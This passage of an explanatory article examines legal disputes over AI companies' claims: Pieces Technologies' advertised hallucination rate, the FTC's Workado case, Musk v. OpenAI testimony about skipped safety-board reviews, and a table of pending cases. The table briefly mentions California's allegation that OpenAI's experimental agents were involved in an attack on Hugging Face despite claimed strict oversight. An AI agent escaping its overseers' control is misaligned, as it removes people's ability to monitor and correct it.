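Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which would mean the software almost never made up something seriously wrong. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and said in September 2024 that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals.

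The settlement deals with how Pieces defined and calculated its error rate, and Paxton's office did not publish a competing figure. If the company advertises such a rate, it must explain what the rate means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check its claims. Pieces denied breaking the law, said it had stated its error rate accurately and paid no penalty.

The missing explanation matters because a rate of one per 100,000 could describe very different products. If it counts errors per summary, a hospital would see one severe error in every 100,000 summaries. If it counts errors per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, about one summary in 5,000 would contain one. The company must also decide which errors are severe. Supporting the claim with tests alone would take about 300,000 independent checks without a severe error, by the rule of three.

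Like any settlement, this one does not establish that the figure was false, and under Texas law this kind of agreement is not an admission of a past violation. Paxton, as the investigator, concluded that the figures were likely inaccurate, but no court has tested that conclusion.

The FTC used a more direct method against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general content in independent testing, because Workado had built it mainly for academic writing. That case also ended in a settlement, but it gave outsiders a measurement that contradicted the advertised figure.

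### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft used a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, produced testimony about whether these reviews always took place before release. OpenAI denied Musk's accusations and said he was trying to harm a competitor.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model did not need to go to the board. She said that when she checked with the company's senior lawyer, his account differed from Altman's. Altman testified that he considered himself honest and trustworthy. Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but weaker evidence of why the two accounts differed, since Altman could have misunderstood the lawyer.

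Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing OpenAI for more powerful AI, testified about the unreviewed tests of GPT-4 in India that Microsoft had already confirmed. Campbell said the model itself had not posed a great risk, but that the companies needed to set a good precedent. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she said she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Her evidence supports a finding that the companies once skipped a review they had set up, but not a finding that the release was dangerous or that they often skipped reviews.

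The court never had to decide any of this, because in May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not show whether OpenAI followed its review process or ignored safety, and a win for Musk on the charitable-mission claims would not have shown that either.

The testimony could still be useful in other cases. If Murati were unavailable to testify in California's lawsuit, the state could ask to use her earlier testimony, because OpenAI had a chance to question her. The judge would first have to decide that OpenAI had a similar reason to challenge her testimony in both cases. She described events from years before the Hugging Face attack, so her testimony would reveal little about how OpenAI monitored its agents in July 2026.

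### Claims, evidence and status

| Case | Claim in dispute | Best public evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *California v. OpenAI* | OpenAI kept its experimental agents under strict control and constant oversight (the state's paraphrase) | OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Allegations only; no public ruling |
| Midas Project complaint under SB 53 | OpenAI followed its own safety framework | The framework's wording, which OpenAI called ambiguous | Accusation by a watchdog; no known enforcement |
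| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to help | Adam's conversations, including more than 100 referrals by OpenAI's count | No known verdict; OpenAI denies causing his death |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI reviews apparent threats and may refer them to the police | OpenAI's acknowledgement that it banned an account in June 2025 and did not alert the police | Pending; conversations due for release on 8 December |
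| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The advertised figure; the state published no competing measurement | Settled in 2024 without an admission |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | A safety board reviewed powerful models before release | Campbell's testimony and Microsoft's confirmation about India | Musk lost because he sued too late; no finding on safety |
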